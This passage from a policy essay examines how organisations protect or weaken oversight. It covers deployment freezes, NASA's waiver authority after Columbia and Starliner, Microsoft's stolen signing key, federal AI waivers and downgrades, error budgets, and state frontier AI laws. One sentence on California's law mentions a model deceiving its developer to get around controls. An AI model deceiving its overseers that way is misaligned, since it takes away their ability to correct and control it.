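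A check must provide more protection when the harm can't be undone, such as a death or a copied database. Releasing quickly and repairing later can make sense for a web page, because engineers can often roll back a faulty one within minutes.

Finally, a check can be useful but far too broad. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's streaming service Prime Video, notes that freezes during live events block every change, although only about 5 percent of changes have caused incidents. The researchers built a model to identify the risky ones. In tests on past data, it caught 79 percent of the risky changes, and 93 percent of the changes it flagged were risky.

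If those rates held in use, the model would stop about 43 of every 1,000 changes and let 957 through, including 11 that cause incidents. A freeze would stop all 1,000. Eleven incidents might be tolerable in an ordinary week but far too many during a major live event. The researchers had not yet tried the model during such an event.

Meta narrowed its freezes in a similar way. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), at one stage the company had experts choose sensitive parts of the code and blocked changes only to those. Even that rule was too broad, because it stopped engineers from editing a harmless comment in a sensitive file.

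### The successes nobody investigates

Most of the eight cases became public because something went wrong or somebody complained. The Pentagon is an exception, since it published its own order. An organization that removed an unnecessary form without causing harm would not prompt an NTSB investigation or a whistleblower complaint.

Suppose 100 organizations drop the hypothetical review, and each then has a 5 percent chance of a serious incident every year. Within three years, about 14 will have had one. People who read accident reports will learn about those 14, while people who go to technology conferences will hear from some of the other 86. Both groups will draw confident but wrong conclusions about the risk.

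The success stories have biases too. Stanke and Elemary describe how the restaurant chain Wendy's streamlined its approval board and got faster, better releases. Stanke works for DORA and Google Cloud, which helped with the project. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the music service reviewed its controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response to the extra code. Spotify contrasts usefully with Amazon, but the account comes from Spotify itself, and a company whose controls had failed would be less eager to describe them.

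Comparison groups would strengthen the evidence, and one case already has one. The Treasury's inspector general checked the DOGE employee's access alongside that of 19 other people, which gave much better evidence of special treatment than the DOGE file alone would have. Capital One's intruder obtained credentials from many other organizations but is known to have taken data from only some of them. Comparing the two groups might show which limits on permissions worked, provided she tried to get data from both. At Social Security, the inspector general could count how many other requests scoring 15 or more the agency refused.

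The Pentagon case would be harder to study. Researchers could compare weapon programs that the testing office stopped overseeing with similar ones it kept. But the office dropped some programs because it judged that they no longer needed oversight, so those programs, like the low-risk code at Meta, might do better whether or not oversight helps.

For routine software changes, a company could run an experiment by randomly sending similar changes to either a board or a colleague on the team. Detecting a rise in incidents from 1.6 to 2 percent would take roughly 18,000 changes in each group. That is about a year's worth at an average firm in the FCA's review, judging by the published totals. A company unwilling to randomize individual changes could abolish the board in one division at a time, in random order, and compare those divisions with the ones still waiting.

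Such an experiment wouldn't work for the most serious risks. Nobody should randomly assign copies of the Social Security database to weaker protection, and a disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening each year is too rare for one organization to measure the risk. Researchers would have to pool data on near misses from many organizations, including those where nothing has gone wrong yet.

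## Institutional designs that protect oversight

There are no experiments on the most serious risks, so the evidence on how to protect oversight comes mostly from institutions that rewrote their rules after an accident or breach, and from how well those rules held up after public attention faded.

### Waivers at NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the heat shield on the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had gradually accepted these strikes, as it had accepted the damaged seals on Challenger.

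Investigators found a "broken safety culture" at NASA in which cost and schedule took priority over safety, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s. The investigators wanted to take the power to grant waivers away from the people running the program. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigating board.

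The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* describe an independent engineering authority that would be the only body allowed to waive technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs.

Suppose a manager wants to launch with a valve that has failed one of its tests. If the program controls its own requirements, the manager can ask a colleague working toward the same launch date to waive the test. Under the board's design, the manager would have to persuade an engineer who gains nothing from an on-time launch and whose salary comes from outside the program.

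NASA adopted much of this. Its 2004 implementation plan described a new Engineering and Safety Center that carries out independent tests and reviews across the agency. NASA also set up technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, with funding separate from the programs they oversee. If a technical authority disagrees with a program manager, the dispute goes up both chains of command, to the administrator if necessary. When a decision puts people in greater danger, NASA's rules also call for the consent of those taking the risk, such as the astronauts, a say that the people listed in the Social Security database did not have.

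NASA departed from one part of the board's plan by eventually running the engineering authority largely through its field centers instead of a single body at headquarters. Engineers at the centers know the hardware better, but the centers depend on the programs for work, which makes the authority less independent.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011, but this is weaker evidence that the reforms worked than it looks. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 68 percent chance of completing the next 22 safely without any improvement.

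Having technical authorities at NASA did not guarantee that concerns about Boeing's Starliner capsule would prevail. In June 2024, several of the capsule's thrusters failed while it was carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. An investigation team found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry its crews had at times overridden concerns about Starliner's technical problems, Aerospace America reported. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", according to The Space Review. NASA was more cautious about the return flight. It brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home months later in a SpaceX capsule.

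NASA announced the team's findings in February 2026 and classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. According to NASA, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, recommended the same month that the agency require timely declarations of mishaps and close calls. The Columbia board had wanted the independent authority it proposed to decide what counted as an anomaly. Starliner shows why that power matters, since a program that can delay classifying a mishap can also delay the investigation that follows.

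An independent authority with separate funding can refuse a waiver, but it also needs enough engineers to know when it should. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel's principles for technical authority include adequate resources, sustained support from leaders, and independence from cost and schedule pressure. The panel worried that departures and uncertain budgets were weakening NASA's oversight of its commercial partners. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that cuts would shrink NASA's workforce to its smallest size since 1960.

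### Microsoft's stolen key and the board that investigated it

In 2023, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, including US federal agencies. They had stolen a signing key from Microsoft, TechTarget reported. Microsoft uses such keys to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so the hackers could forge tokens and read email without a password.

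Companies limit this danger by rotating keys, or replacing them regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft rotated the keys for this service by hand until 2021, according to Windows Report's *CSRB accuses Microsoft of neglecting its security systems*. It stopped after manual rotation contributed to a major outage, and it did not build an automatic replacement, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023, as reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack*. Microsoft had given up a safeguard to keep its service running, much as Uber had held back emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

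The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the Department of Homeland Security convened to study major breaches, informed the public about the security failures behind the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the board's finding that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". The board also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and urged the company to pause new features until it had fixed its security.

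Microsoft started a repair program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, five months before the board's report, so the board did not prompt all of the changes. After the report, Microsoft expanded the program, told employees to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted, and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. It also automated the rotation of its signing keys. Joyce (2024), who served on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* days after the report came out that he had already seen significant effort by Microsoft.

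Microsoft's reforms did not prevent attackers from breaking into organizations in July 2025 through flaws in SharePoint, another of its products, after its first fix proved incomplete. That breach alone does not show that the reforms failed, since Microsoft might have suffered more without them.

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. It could do this easily because the board was based on an executive order and a department charter, not a law. The board could not issue subpoenas and relied on companies to cooperate, as Microsoft did. Its private-sector members kept their jobs in the industry, which created conflicts of interest. The Microsoft review was only its third, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft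 Online Exchange Incident*.

The NTSB, which investigated Uber's crash, has a much firmer legal basis. Congress created it by statute, made it independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s, and gave it subpoena power. Its five full-time members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. A president cannot abolish it by order and may legally remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection has limits too. President Trump removed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

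A statute also doesn't ensure that an investigator gets what it asks for. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, yet when it audited DOGE's access, several agencies withheld theirs and two challenged its authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). Even with full records, an investigator can usually only recommend changes. After the Tempe crash, for example, NTSB's recommendations did not lead federal regulators to evaluate companies' safety plans.

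### Federal AI waivers and the easier way out

NASA's system separates the person who wants a waiver from the one who grants it. The White House budget office's 2025 memo on AI, M-25-21, instead gives the power to one official, the agency's chief AI officer, who must justify each waiver in writing and report it. The National Archives told its chief AI officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The Pentagon's waiver board has no comparable requirement to give reasons.

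Agencies have hardly used the waivers. When reporters checked agencies' published lists of AI uses after the April 2026 deadline, the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in effect, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The department had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But it had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

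This doesn't necessarily show that agencies are following the rules, because they have an easier way to avoid them. The memo presumes that certain kinds of AI, including tools for deciding on federal benefits or jobs, are high-impact. An official can overturn that presumption by documenting that the tool's output isn't a "principal basis" for a decision and notifying the chief AI officer, whose approval isn't required. The agency must publish a summary of the determination, but the budget office sees the full version only if it asks.

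In the 2025 inventories, agencies declared 110 such uses not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of these decisions are surely right. Around the April deadline, for example, the Energy Department relabeled two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Others deserve more scrutiny. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. At least one of the 32 helped FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

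The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, widened this route in August 2026. It advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. OPM's chief information officer wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been applying the high-impact label to any use of AI in hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can summarize and recommend candidates, and so greatly affect who gets hired, without undergoing the required tests.

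OPM's reasoning works only if the official does the review. Two months later, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The remark came from one department and was not specifically about hiring. But if an agency exempts a tool from safeguards because a person checks its work, and then loses the people who do the checking, it has neither the safeguards nor the review.

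Brookings found that agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, and that more than 85 percent of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Missing information doesn't prove that nobody tested the tool, and agencies compiled these lists before the deadline. Some agencies improved afterwards. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others. NASA said its one high-impact tool had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

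The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop checked. FedScoop also reported that the Small Business Administration first published a list of its AI uses in March 2026, although Congress had required annual lists in a 2022 law.

Some evidence supports lighter rules. Brookings interviewed current and former federal technologists and concluded that a risk-averse culture slows useful projects. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier, and stricter labeling could discourage more projects. However, OPM reminded agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit the use of a tool.

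Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, suggested the simpler test of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many minor tools, which would need lighter checks. A smaller change would be to require agencies to report each downgrade to the budget office within 30 days, as they must for waivers. Officials would then have less reason to choose a downgrade over a waiver.

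### Error budgets

Software companies often handle the conflict between speed and reliability by agreeing on a limit before anyone has a launch to defend. Google's reliability engineers popularized this method, called an error budget. The people who build a service and the people who run it set a target for availability, the share of time the service works. The error budget is the downtime the target allows, which the builders may use up on risky releases.

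A service with a 99.9 percent availability target may be down for 0.1 percent of a 30-day period, or 43.2 of 43,200 minutes. If one faulty release takes the service down for 12 minutes and another for 20, the team has 11.2 minutes left in its downtime budget and may keep releasing. If a third fault causes 15 minutes of downtime, the budget is used up, and the team may release only urgent repairs until enough of the earlier downtime falls outside the 30-day period.

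The target determines how strict the rule is. The last column shows how much of the budget an outage like the one on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 would use, assuming the whole service was down for six hours.

| Availability target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Budget used by a six-hour outage |
|--|--|--|
| 99% | 432 minutes | 83% |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | About 8 months' worth |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | Almost 7 years' worth |

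The budget also gives teams that want to release often a reason to test well and start with a small group of users. If a company counts downtime by the share of users affected, a fault that reaches 1 percent of them for an hour uses only 0.6 minutes of the budget. While the budget lasts, teams can release without asking a board for permission, which avoids much of the waiting that makes approval boards unpopular.

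An error budget rule pauses launches once a service has used up its allowed downtime. Managers can defeat the rule by choosing a loose target, not counting certain outages, or exempting the launch they care about most. Exemptions are the most tempting because the budget often runs out when the team is busiest. An exemption should therefore require the signature of a named executive other than the one who promised the launch date.

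The larger limitation is that the budget covers only harm that is frequent, measurable and repairable. The theft at Capital One would have used none of an availability budget, because copying the records didn't take anything offline. A budget is also unsuitable for fatal harm, because no sensible company would agree on an acceptable number of deaths per month.

Error budgets can also apply to failures other than downtime. Meta could set a limit in advance on how many missed risks it will tolerate from its AI reviews. If auditors rechecked 300 automated approvals in a sensitive area and found more misses than the limit allowed, people would take over reviews in that area until Meta had fixed the cause. The evidence for error budgets comes largely from companies describing their own practice, so it is more useful for understanding how the method works than for measuring how many outages it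 prevents.

### State laws on frontier AI

An error budget binds a company only as long as its executives want it to, and the same is true of the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves. Three states have passed laws that turn some of the promises in those policies into legal duties, but most of these duties had not taken effect by early December 2026.

| Law | Status | Main duties for large developers |
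|--|--|--|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration has opened | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states |
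| Illinois, audit requirement | Starts in 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year |

The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) said in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois is the first state to require audits of such developers.

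California's main addition to self-regulation is a legal requirement that large developers follow their own published frameworks. Developers may still rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Requiring a company to follow its own framework gives it a reason to promise less in that framework. A lawyer advising a developer would probably recommend replacing "we will pause training" with "we will consider appropriate measures". California doesn't require anyone to approve a framework, so pressure for firmer commitments would have to come from competition, customers and critics.

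Incident reports would help regulators notice problems at several companies at once. However, most of the events that California's law requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers therefore don't have to report many instructive near misses.

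Oversight can also depend on whistleblowers. The public learned of the Social Security copy because an insider disclosed it, and he resigned soon afterwards. California forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report one internally. California's protection is strongest for people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem in another team may be less protected. New York's general labor law already protects workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

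The Illinois audits could become the most useful of these duties because an auditor can check whether a company did what it publicly said it would do. Their usefulness will depend largely on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid criticizing it. The FTC's order for Meta reduces this risk by giving the agency a say in choosing the assessor.

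None of the three laws gives an outsider general power to approve or refuse a model's training or release in advance. A company that honestly publishes a weak framework, follows it and reports its incidents on time would comply.

### Which designs are worth their cost

The ranking here weighs how well the record supports each design against what it costs in money and delay.

| Rank | Design | Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
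|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | Outside investigation, protected by law | Good: named repairs at Uber, and at Microsoft from a less protected board | Low, with no delay to ordinary launches | Comes after the harm |
| 2 | Error budget | Thin, but the method is simple to check | Low | Ignores rare or hidden harm |
| 3 | Independent approval | Mixed: adopted after Columbia, strained by Starliner | High in staff and time | Loses its staff or gets overridden |
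| 4 | Controlled waivers | Good evidence of gaps, little of benefit | Low | Relabeling |
| 5 | State disclosure and audit laws | Almost none yet | Low to moderate | Vague frameworks |

Outside investigation ranks first among these designs because it has visibly changed the organizations involved and doesn't require anyone to predict which safeguard will fail. It also costs little compared with a serious accident. The evidence still comes from individual cases, and nobody knows how Uber or Microsoft would have behaved without an investigation.

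The ranking would change for irreversible harm, because independent approval is the only design listed that can stop a launch over a danger that hasn't yet caused measurable harm. That makes it worth its high cost for a crewed spacecraft or a live copy of a national database. For ordinary software, an error budget is likely to achieve more for less money. The state laws rank last only because they are new, and the first Illinois audits could move them up.

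### Do independent reviewers block too much?

The usual objection to independent approval is that reviewers lose nothing by refusing. They are blamed if they approve a system that fails, but hardly anyone notices if they block one that would have saved lives or money. They will therefore ask for another test, and the organization will bear the consequences of the delay.

This objection describes a real incentive, and the Pentagon's slow security authorizations suggest how damaging it can be. But the project's owner has the opposite incentive, because delays hurt the owner, who often bears little of the harm if the system fails, as at Social Security. Giving the owner the final say would replace the first bias with a bias toward deploying too soon.

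There is also little evidence that reviewers refuse too often. The change boards at British financial firms, for instance, seldom rejected anything. The complaint that reviewers are slow is better documented, and staffing is often the reason.

In a hypothetical company, each week of delay costs $50,000, and an independent review lowers the chance of a $20 million incident from 5 to 3 percent. The review is worth $400,000 on average, which is more than the delay costs if the review takes less than eight weeks. A properly staffed office that finishes in four weeks costs the company $200,000 in delay. If managers cut the office's staff and the review takes 12 weeks, the delay costs $600,000, and the critics are right that the review does more harm than good. Restoring the staff is then the sensible remedy, because dropping the review would give up $400,000 of protection to solve a problem that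 the cuts created.

Organizations can also hold reviewers accountable for delays without giving them a stake in the launch. They can set a deadline for each review and, if the reviewer misses it, send the decision to a senior official instead of treating silence as approval. They can require reviewers who reject a project to give their reasons and list the changes that would make it acceptable, and they can publish how long reviews take. The project owner should be able to appeal, as program managers at NASA can, to someone accountable for both missed launches and accidents.
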